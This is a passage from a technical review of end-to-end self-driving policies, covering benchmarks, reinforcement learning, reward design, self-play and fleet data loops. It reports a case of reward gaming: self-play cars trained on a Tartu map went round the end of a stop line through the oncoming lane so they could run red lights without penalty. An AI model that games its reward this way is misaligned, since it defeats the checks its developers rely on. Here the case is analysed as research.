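However, the added feature can change a route's difficulty as well as its familiarity. An oddly parked car replaces a normally parked one, so that comparison is fairly clean. But the fully blocked road, the wall and the pedestrians in the lane are each compared with an empty road. Some of the 53.6% fall in the behaviour category may therefore occur because stopping and waiting is harder than following a lane, even for a policy trained on both. In the obstacle category, the fall is smaller, but final scores are about as low as in the behaviour category because the models were already weak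 on familiar routes.

Driving scores also lose information. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) argues that they combine whether a car attempts a manoeuvre with whether it completes it without contact. A car that never tries to pass an obstacle needs different training from one that tries and clips it. Some infractions also make the driving look worse than it was. With snow or stickers on stop signs, SimLingo's stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs, but it had usually detected the sign and stopped too far from the line.

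CARLA's scenes are only partly realistic, and Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. They regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on the road.

The test also mainly covers policies trained by imitation learning. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) lists UniAD, TransFuser++, Orion, HiP-AD and SimLingo as policies without post-training, but the list isn't conclusive because it also includes AutoVLA, which did have a round of reinforcement learning. Gerstenecker and colleagues used versions of TCP and UniAD trained on a fixed dataset. PlanT 2.0 is not on the *RoG-DAgger* list, but it is also an imitation planner. The seven policies tested include none of the reinforcement-learning planners that *Fail2Drive* cites in its introduction, so the results cannot show whether reinforcement learning would have helped.

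### Newer policies

More recent policies succeed more often on familiar routes, but their success rates drop about as much on changed ones. *AutoAgent0* (October 2026) reported that success rates fell from 95.0% on familiar routes to 75.0% on changed routes for BridgeDrive, from 93.3% to 70.7% for TFv6, and from 83.3% to 68.7% for BevAD, which are relative falls of 21%, 24% and 18%. BridgeDrive did better than any of the original seven policies on both kinds of route, but changing one feature still made it fail five times as often.

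Other work shows that the gap can shrink. Zhong and colleagues trained SimLingo further with a version of DAgger, using a program as the expert, and its success rate on the changed routes rose from 55% to 63%. It began to slow and stop at fully blocked roads, although its new training routes contained none. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports 94% for BridgeDrive with an additional system supervising it, but that score is for the whole system and does not mean that the policy itself generalises better.

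### Rare scenes from real roads

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo test built from 4,021 recorded segments of real driving in unusual situations, with views from eight cameras. The situations include animals on the road, cyclists losing control and emergency vehicles blocking the way.

The researchers estimated how rare these situations are by searching logs covering 6.39 million miles, using automatic rules and a language model. The search returned 6,888 miles, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, which gives the dataset's figure of 0.03% of miles. This figure covers all the situations together, so each one, such as a uniformed person directing traffic around roadworks, is rarer still. It excludes situations that the search missed.

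In an emergency, the recorded path may be only one of several reasonable ones. Waymo therefore asks trained raters to find the moment when the critical event becomes visible and choose three possible five-second paths from that point. Each path starts with 10 points. Raters deduct two points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one path must score 6 or more, the minimum for safe and feasible driving.

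The program then compares the policy's path with the three rated ones at three and five seconds ahead. If the policy's position is close enough to a rated path, the policy gets that path's score. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the limits at three seconds are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthways. Beyond that, the score shrinks by a factor of ten for each further multiple of the limit. With a path rated 10, a policy 1.2 metres to the side gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. The program averages the scores for the best match at each of the two times, with a minimum of 4.

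Poutine scored highest among the 2025 entries with published reports, at 7.986. Five others scored between 7.54 and 7.78. The minimum score is 4, so Poutine's result is about two-thirds of the way from 4 to the maximum of 10. A policy could average 8 by always matching a path rated 8. It could also do so by matching a perfect path two times in three and missing all the rated paths the third time, which would be far more worrying in a car.

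Poutine had also used this score as its reward in reinforcement learning. Xu, Lin and colleagues think this is the main reason it gained more from reinforcement learning than AutoVLA, whose reward was distance from the recorded path. In a separate check, training a simple baseline on the dataset's rare scenes raised the score only from 7.14 to 7.22 on an internal test.

WOD-E2E measures how well a policy plans in rare situations, but it has no matching set of ordinary scenes, so it can't show how much worse the policy plans in rare situations than in ordinary ones. It is also only an open-loop test.

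### When the plan moves the car

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, tested how well policies with good open-loop scores drive when they control the car. They converted recorded scenes into simulations and let eleven trained policies drive for eight seconds at a time. The main set had 421 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans on real recordings. Some policies' reported NAVSIM scores are near human level. The closed-loop score in *BridgeSim* multiplies the share of the route completed by the average quality of the driving. The human reference scored 91.1, and the policies scored between 26.3 and 64.8.

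Collisions accounted for little of that gap. Every policy scored above 93 for avoiding at-fault collisions, compared with 98.2 for the human. Scores ranged from 68 to 94 for staying on the drivable area and from 46 to 82 for route completion, compared with 99 for the human on both. The typical failure was leaving the road or completing too little of the route.

The best of the eleven was openpilot, a driver-assistance model for consumer cars. According to *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapted it for a driving competition, openpilot can keep its lane and follow another car but cannot turn at intersections. Since it still ranked first, an eight-second run evidently leaves out much of what a trip requires.

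Zhao and colleagues found two causes of the gap. The simulator's images differed from the ones the policies had trained on, and adding a network to translate between the two recovered much of the performance lost to this difference. The larger problem was the training objective. Open-loop training scores a whole four-second plan at once, as though the car would carry it out in full and other road users would not react. In practice, the car replans along the way, errors compound and other road users do react. The correlation between open-loop and closed-loop results fell sharply as the runs grew from 4 to 16 seconds.

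DiffusionDriveV2 shows the risk of improving the wrong score. It added reinforcement learning to DiffusionDrive, with a reward computed open-loop. It scored higher than DiffusionDrive on NAVSIM but lower in BridgeSim, with 29.8 against 43.3.

The researchers also raised another policy, RAP, from 52.1 to 80.9 without retraining it. Besides translating the images, their method chose differently among the paths RAP proposed and kept to an earlier plan unless a new one was better. So RAP had often proposed good paths but picked worse ones. The method assumes an accurate map and good estimates of other vehicles' motion, which a real car may not have.

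Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better than others. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results and found no significant link between a policy's distance from the human path and its closed-loop driving score. NAVSIM's score, which accounts for collisions and leaving the road, ranked policies in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test (rank correlation 0.90, where 1 means identical order), but only eight policies had both results. The finding is compatible with the low scores in BridgeSim because a ranking doesn't measure how well any policy drives.

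Letting the policy steer also exposes shortcuts. *AutoE2E* (2026) tested its policy in five reconstructed street scenes. The policy hit nothing, but in four scenes it left the road within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds of taking control. The paper attributes this to the copycat problem, with the policy relying on a record of the car's own recent turning, which is one of its inputs. When the drives were replayed with that record set to zero, the planned path stayed within about 2 degrees of straight, even where the car had drifted 5 to 10 degrees off its lane.

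*Driving on Memory* tested a different shortcut by replacing a planner's cameras with stored information about each place. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop CARLA benchmark, the planner averaged 9.0% across five skills such as merging and emergency braking, compared with 35.7% with cameras and 3.0% with neither cameras nor memory. Knowing the place helped a little, but the planner still handled interactive traffic poorly without cameras.

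### The size and kind of the failures

These results cannot be combined into one figure. In Fail2Drive, a single unfamiliar feature reduces a policy's successes by roughly a fifth to a quarter, in both older and newer policies. BridgeSim's gap is much larger, but it includes the effects of strange images and of training for the wrong objective, and the scenes are often less unusual. WOD-E2E has the most realistic rare situations and the least demanding test. None of the three gives a crash rate, which would also require knowing how often each situation occurs on the road and how severe the failures are.

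The results agree more closely on the kind of failure. Policies cope when an unfamiliar object calls for a familiar response, such as braking for a deer. They do much worse when a scene calls for a different response from the usual one. TransFuser++ detected a vehicle and kept going, PlanT 2.0 had exact positions and still failed, and RAP did not choose better paths that it had proposed. More pictures of unusual objects would help with the pigs and crocodiles, but these other failures come from choosing the wrong action.

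## What does reinforcement learning add, and where can a car practise?

Reinforcement learning scores actions by their consequences, so a policy can learn from crashes, near misses and recoveries that no human driver recorded. But the policy will still be undertrained on situations that never come up in the simulator, whatever reward is used.

### Driving as a decision problem

*PerlAD* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats driving as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the policy cannot see everything that affects what happens next. The state includes all of those things, such as a child hidden behind a parked van. The observation is what the sensors pick up, here the van and an empty lane. After each action, such as a new target speed, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and the policy receives a reward and a new observation. "Markov" means that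 the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

The policy π gives each possible action a a probability π(a | o), where o is the observation. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to maximise the expected discounted reward:

J(θ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over the policy's rollouts. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Xiaomi's *DriveZero* uses γ = 0.99 with five decisions a second, so a 50-point penalty for a collision four seconds away counts as 50 × 0.99²⁰, or about 41 points. With γ = 0.9, it would count as about 6, and the policy would have little reason to brake early.

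### From rewards to new weights

The policy-gradient method needs no formula for how traffic responds to the car. The policy picks actions at random according to their current probabilities, the simulator plays out the results, and the training program changes the weights in the direction

∇J(θ) = E[Σ Aₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | oₜ)],

where the sum runs over the steps of a rollout. The term ∇ ln π(aₜ | oₜ) is the change in the weights that would make the action at step t more likely. The advantage, Aₜ, measures how much better that action turned out than the policy's usual result in the same situation. If Aₜ is positive, the action becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

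To estimate the advantage, developers train a second network, the critic, to predict the discounted reward still to come, V(o). The surprise after one step is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ).

Suppose the critic predicts 4 points while the car waits behind the van. The car then pulls out, gets no immediate reward and faces a bus, so the critic's prediction drops to −6. The surprise is 0 + 0.99 × (−6) − 4 = −9.94, so pulling out counts as a mistake before any collision happens.

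Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAD*, also count later surprises:

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly later surprises affect the credit or blame given to an earlier action. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a surprise ten steps after the action still has just over half its weight. Training on a crash therefore makes the small steering errors that led to it less likely, which directly addresses the compounding errors of imitation.

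One batch of rollouts shows only how the old policy drives, so a big change based on it can ruin the new one. Most of the systems below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discourages big changes by maximising

E[min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ)].

The ratio ρₜ is π(aₜ | oₜ) / π₀(aₜ | oₜ), where π₀ is the version of the policy that generated the rollouts. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest limit. Say ε is 0.2 and the old policy braked with probability 10%. If braking turned out well, raising that probability above 12% before the next batch doesn't increase the training objective any further. If it turned out badly, neither does lowering the probability below 8%.

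Many small updates can still add up to a strange driver. To keep a policy near its starting point, developers can subtract a penalty from the objective:

J(θ) − β E[KL(π ‖ μ)], with KL(π ‖ μ) = Σ π(a | o) ln[π(a | o) / μ(a | o)]

The sum runs over all actions. The reference policy μ is usually the imitation-trained one that reinforcement learning started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the reference policy swerves 10% of the time and otherwise keeps its lane, a policy that swerves 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.04, and one that swerves 50% of the time has a divergence of 0.51.

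In undertrained scenarios, this penalty is a problem because it is strongest when the right response is one that human recordings hardly ever show. If the reference policy would stop on an open road only once in a thousand times, a policy that stops there nine times in ten has a divergence of 5.9. The policy also has to try such a rare response by chance before training can reinforce it.

### What the reward pays for

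Suppose pulling into a gap saves time worth 5 points and carries a 2% risk of collision, while waiting scores 0. With a collision penalty of 100, pulling in scores 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 3 points on average, so the policy pulls in. With a penalty of 1,000, it scores 5 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −15, so the policy waits. The two choices have the same average score at a penalty of 250.

A very large crash penalty produces a car that hardly moves. The policy accepts the gap only if the risk of a crash is below 5 divided by the penalty, which is 1 in 20,000 for a penalty of 100,000. Few gaps in city traffic are that safe, and the policy can always avoid the penalty by standing still. The problem is worse early in training, because a clumsy policy crashes in gaps that a competent one could take, so it may learn to stay put before it learns to drive. Some designers therefore add a small reward for movement.

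Real reward values contain similar trade-offs. In PerlAD, Gao and colleagues deduct 50 points for hitting a pedestrian, 30 for a vehicle and 10 for a traffic cone, and give at most 1 point for progress along the path. If these were the only terms and each collision were penalised once, finishing the path would justify up to a 2% risk of hitting a pedestrian. The full reward also penalises distance from the human driver's recorded path, partly because they found it hard to write rules for everything a driver should do, such as slowing for a stop sign.

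When a reward adds up points, a policy can also offset bad driving with points earned elsewhere. The *DriveZero* reward limits this by multiplying six scores between 0 and 1 for safety, compliance and comfort at each step, so a zero on any of them reduces that step's credit to zero. Serious events such as collisions carry separate penalties and end the rollout.

A policy can also learn to exploit a gap in its training reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with a penalty for crossing the stop line at a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars swung into the oncoming lane, went round the end of the line and ran the light without a penalty. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. In most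 of the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but the training reward did not.

### Streets rebuilt from recordings

To practise, a camera-based policy needs images from positions the recording car never occupied. 3D Gaussian splatting provides them by rebuilding a recorded scene from millions of small, soft blobs, which a computer can draw from a new viewpoint.

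For RAD, Gao and colleagues recorded 2,000 hours of expert driving and picked out 4,305 clips of dense traffic with a high risk of collision. They rebuilt each clip as a separate scene, using 3,968 for training and 337 for testing. The policy first learned to recognise lanes and road users, then to imitate the human drivers, and finally to drive in the rebuilt scenes. It lost points for hitting a moving object, hitting a fixed one, straying too far from the human's path or turning too far from the human's heading. Any of these ended the rollout, because the images usually become unreliable afterwards.

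During this last stage, the researchers alternated reinforcement-learning steps with imitation steps, which keep the driving human-like much as a KL penalty would.

| Reinforcement steps : imitation steps | Collision ratio | Average deviation from the human's path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 0.229 | 0.238 |
| 1 : 0 | 0.143 | 0.345 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.137 | 0.274 |
| 4 : 1 | 0.089 | 0.257 |
| 8 : 1 | 0.125 | 0.323 |

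The best mix of imitation and reinforcement learning collided in 30 of the 337 test scenes (a collision ratio of 0.089), compared with 77 for imitation alone. That is a large improvement, but colliding in one scene in eleven is still very poor driving, even in scenes chosen for their danger.

The collision penalties alone were not enough. They discourage crashes but do not indicate what the policy should do instead, so the researchers added training terms that favour braking when the collision is ahead, accelerating when it is behind, and steering away from a fixed obstacle. Without these terms, the collision ratio was 0.249, slightly worse than with imitation alone. Removing only the penalty for hitting moving objects also raised the ratio, to 0.238.

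The other road users in RAD only replay their recorded movements, so if the policy slows down where the human didn't, the car behind drives into it. The policy then learns to avoid a driver who would have braked on a real road. It also can't practise recovering from a big mistake, or find a very different way around an obstacle, if leaving the human's path ends the rollout. Gao and colleagues add that the rebuilt images are weakest for pedestrians, low light and views the cameras never recorded.

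### A teacher that sees everything

Drawing realistic images is slow. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) built a simplified renderer that ran about a thousand times as fast as HUGSIM, a simulator based on Gaussian splatting. *DriveZero* uses no images during practice. Its teacher policy receives the true positions of all nearby road users, the map and the traffic lights, and a camera-only student learns from the teacher afterwards.

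The Xiaomi team turned 922,703 scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of real drives, into small interactive worlds. In these worlds, pedestrians move as they did in the recordings, and many of the cars follow a simple car-following rule called the Intelligent Driver Model. The teacher started from random weights and learned by PPO, without copying any human driving. Training took about 21 hours on 96 graphics processors, with up to 196,608 worlds running at once.

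In 15-second closed-loop tests with recorded traffic, the teacher scored 95.16 out of 100, while a replay of the human's drive scored 93.53. On a harder set, the scores were 89.97 and 85.96. By nuPlan's measure of progress, safety, compliance and comfort, practice made the teacher a better driver than the humans in the recordings it started from.

Distillation passes the teacher's skill to the student. For each recorded moment, the teacher drives four seconds ahead from the true positions, and the student learns to propose the same path from four camera images. The student scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, level with the human driver, and 95.3 after training on another 237,000 simulated scenes.

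In a controlled comparison with a smaller image network, a student trained on human paths scored 93.92, and one trained on the teacher's paths scored 93.61. The score rose to 94.41 only when the training data also included the teacher's paths to other destinations from the same starting point, such as a turn where the human had gone straight. The gain came mainly from the teacher's ability to supply paths that the recordings didn't contain.

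The student itself learns from recorded frames and never practises, so its errors can still compound. In HUGSIM, where its plans move the car, the version with extra simulated scenes averaged 46.6 out of 100, beating the previous best of 38.5. But its scores ranged from 81.9 on easy scenes to 24.7 on hard ones.

Another problem is that the teacher can see behind vans. It slows down when a child is standing behind one and drives past when nobody is. These two scenes can look identical from the student's view, and because most vans hide no child, the student learns mainly to drive past. Rowe and colleagues, whose method also uses an all-seeing teacher, acknowledge that a student may be unable to compensate for such hidden information.

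Xiaomi has also put a version of the teacher on a small fleet, where it takes its inputs from the cars' own detection and mapping software. The company describes a demonstration on a crowded city road but reports no collision or human intervention rates. The deployment therefore shows that the policy can run in a real car, but provides little evidence of how safe it is.

### Cars that practise on each other

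In self-play, the same policy controls many road users at once, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy does. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple for self-play. Up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians start at random points on one of eight maps and head for random destinations. They receive positions and speeds instead of images, and nobody scripts dangerous encounters. In under ten days, one machine with eight graphics processors simulated 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving.

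GIGAFLOW gives each driver a different mix of reward values so that they don't all behave alike. Sisask and colleagues did the same in Tartu. Their drivers gain 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint and lose C(1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle, where v is the speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a driver with C = 1 loses 2 points, as much as eight waypoints earn. A driver with C = 0.1 loses only 0.2 points, less than one waypoint earns, so it can come out ahead by driving recklessly. Drivers can't see each other's reward values, so each must learn to cope with both careful and reckless drivers.

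GIGAFLOW also partly corrects training's focus on ordinary driving. On a straight, quiet road the critic predicts the outcome well, so the advantage is close to zero and there is little to learn. The training program discards such samples, which can be up to 80% of the total. Rare situations therefore influence training more than their frequency alone would allow, provided they occur in the simulator.

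The cars learned to merge reliably when an obstruction forced several lanes into one only after about 90 million kilometres of practice. The finished policy outperformed the best specialised policies on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo recordings, without training on data from any of them. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and its fault. Many of the others were already present when the scenario began, or happened when a simulated car swerved into the policy's car.

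Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving, over 3 million kilometres, between incidents. In that test, all the road users ran the same policy with safety-first settings, and the researchers reduced the random disturbances. The result is weak evidence about driving among people, and the researchers say that claims about real roads must wait until someone transfers the policy to a real road.

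Policies that learn only by driving with each other (self-play) can also develop conventions that differ from human ones. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a give-way line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, where human drivers would expect the car on the side road to do so. Hiding the line from both cars changed the outcome only once. *SPACeR* (2025) calls divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and counters it by rewarding the policy for staying close to a large model of human driving.

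Rowe and colleagues extended self-play to camera-based policies. Their simulator, Gigapixel, draws road users as boxes, lanes as flat strips and traffic lights as small spheres. A teacher with access to the true positions first learns by reinforcement learning. A student then drives every car from the drawn images and learns by DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. Finally, the researchers adapt the image-processing layers to real photographs and leave the planning layers unchanged.

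The method helped considerably in HUGSIM, where a version that outputs a single path scored 33.2, compared with 20.7 for the same network trained on human driving. Most of the benefit seems to come from practice in general. Of the methods trained in Gigapixel, plain imitation scored 18.6 in HUGSIM, DAgger with one practising car scored 30.1, and self-play scored 33.2.

In the most hostile HUGSIM scenes, the version of the self-play policy that chooses among several paths scored 21.6, against 32.5 for its imitation-trained counterpart. It gave way to aggressive drivers and often got stuck, while the imitation-trained policy tended to drive fast enough to escape them. Across the whole benchmark, however, the self-play policy collided at lower speeds, averaging 1.95 metres per second against 5.27. Whether that makes it the better driver depends on how heavily getting stuck should be penalised.

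### Worlds that a network imagines

Zeng and Dong's survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) describes how a policy can practise inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how a scene will develop after a given action. Think2Drive, for example, runs many imagined rollouts in parallel on a compressed description of the scene, which takes much less computation than generating images. The predictions can drift from reality over a long rollout, because each one becomes the input for the next and errors accumulate.

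A world model also has the same gaps as the recordings it learns from. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a November paper from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested this on dashcam footage of 100 real accidents. Each model received one image from shortly before the collision and the path the camera car actually took, then generated video of the next moments. Even when the image came from half a second before impact, the world models Vista and GEM showed a collision in only 9 and 12 of the 100 scenes, respectively.

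The models had learned almost entirely from dangerous moments that ended safely, so they generated safe endings. The camera car often left the path it was supposed to follow, or the car ahead kept pace so the gap never closed. In one scene generated by Vista, a crossing van disappeared.

Such optimism would be a serious problem in a simulator used for reinforcement learning. For the gap with a 2% risk and the penalty of 1,000, a model that shows only 9% of the collisions would make the risk appear to be 0.18% and cut the expected penalty from 20 points to 1.8. Going now seems worth 3.2 points, so the policy goes. Reinforcement learning would also steer the policy towards such errors, because dangerous actions earn the most where the model makes them.

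The Wisconsin researchers corrected the bias by training their own model on 6,194 clips of crashes as well as thousands of clips of uneventful driving. They also gave errors around other road users extra weight in training, because a crash often occupies a small part of the image. The new model showed a collision in 86 of the 100 accident scenes.

It also had more false alarms, predicting collisions in 8% of uneventful dashcam clips, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. The exact rate is uncertain because there were only 50 of these clips. But if it held for the gap example, with a penalty of 1,000 for a crash, false alarms alone would lower the average score by 80 points, and the policy would never pull out. A simulator for training has to get the probability of a crash roughly right, which is harder than showing that one can happen.

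So far, the researchers have used their model to choose between plans, not to train a policy. In 200 NAVSIM scenes where two policies disagreed and only one succeeded, choosing with Vista scored 0.637 and choosing with the new model scored 0.783, while perfect choices would have scored 0.959. The researchers also pulled a pedestrian dummy across the path of a human-driven van and had both models choose between braking and driving on at 60 recorded moments. Once the dummy had begun to cross, the new model chose braking in all 30 cases and Vista in 9. Before the crossing, the new model chose braking too early three times.

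Simulated driving is another remedy, besides crash footage. In *ReSim*, a 2025 conference paper, Yang, Chitta and colleagues added 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator to their model's training data, some of them from cars that steered and changed speed at random. Simulated crashes do no damage, and the simulator records exactly what the car did. The model followed unsafe paths more faithfully than earlier models did. A second network, trained on CARLA's penalties, converts the predicted video into a reward.

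### Beyond the practice ground

Reinforcement learning copes best with new arrangements of familiar things. GIGAFLOW's policy trained on distorted versions of eight artificial maps and still drove well on real street layouts. But GIGAFLOW represents every fixed obstacle as a parked vehicle, so a burning car would be just another obstacle to drive around, and nothing in training would teach the policy to turn back. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that Gigapixel's boxes leave out debris, unusual obstacles, weather and lighting.

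The variety of practice matters a lot. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained self-play policies on different numbers of maps and tested them in traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model.

| Maps used for self-play | At-fault collision rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% |
| 100 | 28.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% |
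| 50,000 | 3.8% |

Thirty minutes of human driving reduced the rate for 100 maps from 28.9% to 16.8%, but three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Even with the human data, a policy that had practised on few maps did far worse than one that had practised on thousands.

The Tartu cars sometimes stopped halfway through a tight turn on CARLA's maps, which they had not trained on, even though there was room to finish it. Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were missing from their training map. Their model that did better on vehicle collisions had a driving score of 29 on one set of CARLA routes, where GIGAFLOW's policy scored 93. GIGAFLOW had the advantage of having practised on CARLA maps and using a network about ten times as large.

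Physical differences can matter as much as street layouts. Sisask and colleagues found that their cars steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress until training randomly varied how strongly each car responded to its controls.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) compares policies trained by reinforcement learning in one CARLA town and tested in four others. Three of the policies completed an average of 14.3%, 6.8% and 5.8% of their tasks in the new towns. The least successful of the three had the slowest collisions, at 4.9 km/h compared with about 11 km/h for the other two. The paper attributes this to the policy's awareness of risk, though slow driving could produce the same figure.

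*DiDrive* (2026) reports a better result, with its policy driving well in a CARLA town where it had not trained. The policy used offline reinforcement learning, which applies rewards to a fixed set of recorded experience rather than to new practice.

A new town changes the streets, junctions and traffic all at once, so these tests can't show which unfamiliar feature caused a failure. Fail2Drive's paired routes could isolate it, and Gerstenecker and colleagues have released tools for building more of them. Testing a policy on those routes before and after reinforcement learning would show directly whether practice helps it handle a blocked road or a painted wall that was absent from its training.

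## How is a fleet's experience turned into new training?

Cars on public roads run into situations that nobody thought to simulate, and developers use the self-improvement loop to train on the ones that go badly. A failure can be lost at any step of the loop, and even if it reaches training, the model can learn the wrong thing from it.

A car is driving on a city motorway when a van pulls in 10 metres ahead, travelling 6 metres per second slower. If the car brakes at once, a steady 1.8 m/s² is enough to match the van's speed without touching it. If the policy reacts one second late, the gap has shrunk to 4 metres and the car must brake hard, at 4.5 m/s². Suppose it reacts late and just misses the van.

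Waymo described its version of the loop in December 2025. Its Driver, its Simulator and its Critic, which grades driving, all derive from one foundation model. In the inner loop, Waymo trains the Driver in the Simulator by reinforcement learning. In the outer loop, the Critic flags poor driving in the logs of driverless trips, and Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments and trains the Driver on them. Waymo then tests the new version in the Simulator, where the Critic checks the fix, and releases it only if its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. Waymo's own description leaves out the Critic's thresholds and error rates, the number of events flagged, and how Waymo generates the alternatives.

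### Noticing the failure

Developers have several ways to find out about the late braking, and each has its own gaps.

| Signal | How it could catch the late braking | How it could miss it | What it could flag wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human takeover | The driver brakes first | The driver trusts the car, or there is no driver | An impatient driver |
| Near miss | Hard braking or a tiny gap | The van happened to leave more room | Hard braking that was the right response |
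| Critic model | It grades the reaction as slow | Its training didn't cover this fault | Unusual but sensible driving |
| Disagreement with a human driver | The human brakes before the policy would have | Both react late | Two acceptable choices |

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used driver takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. One corresponding author lists an address at the Chinese carmaker Changan. Each time a driver takes over, the car automatically saves the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after, including the sensor data, the policy's plans and the driver's corrections. Navigation problems, such as failing to follow a right-turn instruction, accounted for 35.8% of the raw takeovers, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers had 11,162 segments.

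The number of takeovers is a poor measure of progress. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that fewer takeovers need not mean improvement if failures increase. Drivers who trust the car may let it brake late without taking over, which leaves no record of a problem.

Whether a near-miss trigger catches a policy's mistake depends on luck. If the van had left 16 metres instead of 10, the same one-second delay would have required braking at only 1.8 m/s², and a trigger set for hard braking would not have fired.

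Developers can compare a policy with a human driver by running the policy in shadow mode, where it plans in the background while a person drives. This is cheap and safe, but it is only an open-loop test. Zhong and colleagues add that disagreement with an expert doesn't necessarily mean danger, so using disagreement as a trigger can cause interventions in harmless situations.

A driverless car has nobody to take over, so Waymo relies heavily on its Critic. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says the Critic examines the millions of miles its cars drive each week, plus tens of billions in simulation. The company tunes it to catch anything from safety problems and traffic violations to uncomfortable braking, so engineers can concentrate on the most complex cases. Large "teacher" critics help train smaller "student" critics, which go through the logs.

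The August post warns that without a discerning Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework." But the Critic and the Driver come from the same foundation model. If that model tends to miss the early signs that a van is about to change lanes, the Driver may brake late and the Critic may not flag the error. The Critic does have the advantage of reviewing the whole event afterwards, when the van is plainly in the lane. How much that helps would have to be measured, and neither post gives a miss rate.

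### Picking it out of millions of hours

A large fleet records far more than anyone can review. In their survey of training methods, Xu and colleagues sum up common selection methods in a formula for the value of a situation s:

V(s) = w₁R(s) + w₂U(s) + w₃D(s)

R measures the physical risk, U the policy's uncertainty, and D how far the situation lies from the existing training data. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each one counts. The van incident scores high on risk but may score low on uncertainty and distance, because a policy can react late while still being confident, and cut-ins are common. The value also changes with each version of the policy, since a policy learns little from situations it already handles well.

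Selection rules can fail in less obvious ways. To build the Waymo dataset WOD-E2E, Xu and colleagues ran a search that included vehicles cutting "aggressively" across the car's lane, which might miss a gentle cut-in with a late response. The search also relied on automatic labels for the positions and movements of road users, so it could miss objects absent from those labels.

Human review doesn't solve this if reviewers see only the clips the filter selects. For *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving situations, an automatic system scored candidate clips, and only those with 5 points or more went to human checkers, who accepted 81.72% of them. That figure measures how often the filter was right when it selected a clip, but doesn't measure how many good clips it rejected.

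Developers can also use the fleet to collect more examples of a known problem. *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign* describes how Tesla did this for stop signs half hidden by leaves. Engineers noticed that the system's detections of these signs flickered. They trained a detector on the few examples they had and sent it to the cars, which returned tens of thousands of similar images for training.

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, called this cycle the "data engine" (quoted in CleanTechnica, *Tesla's Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot*, 2019). Tesla also ran new networks in shadow mode, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019). The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported in 2021 that the dataset for a new version of Autopilot had gone through the shadow-mode loop seven times and contained a million 10-second videos. These accounts mostly concern networks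 that recognise objects and don't explain how Tesla now corrects the decisions of an end-to-end policy.

A person can label a stop sign correctly by looking at the picture. When the van cuts in, the later frames record it, so a network can learn to predict cut-ins without human labels, but those frames don't show when the car should have braked. *Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, observes that these training loops have worked best where success is easy to detect.

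### Deciding what the car should have done

The simplest way to train on a takeover is to have the policy copy the driver who took over. But when a policy reacts too late, the driver usually reacts even later, so training on the recording would teach the policy to carry on for a second and then brake hard.

Ren and colleagues tested a driving policy before and after training it directly on recorded driving from takeovers. The test scenes were rebuilt from other takeovers that they had kept out of training. The original policy failed in 32 of the 245 valid cut-in scenes. The retrained policy failed in 37, although its results across all types of scene improved. The five extra failures could be chance, but more takeover data clearly didn't fix the cut-in failures.

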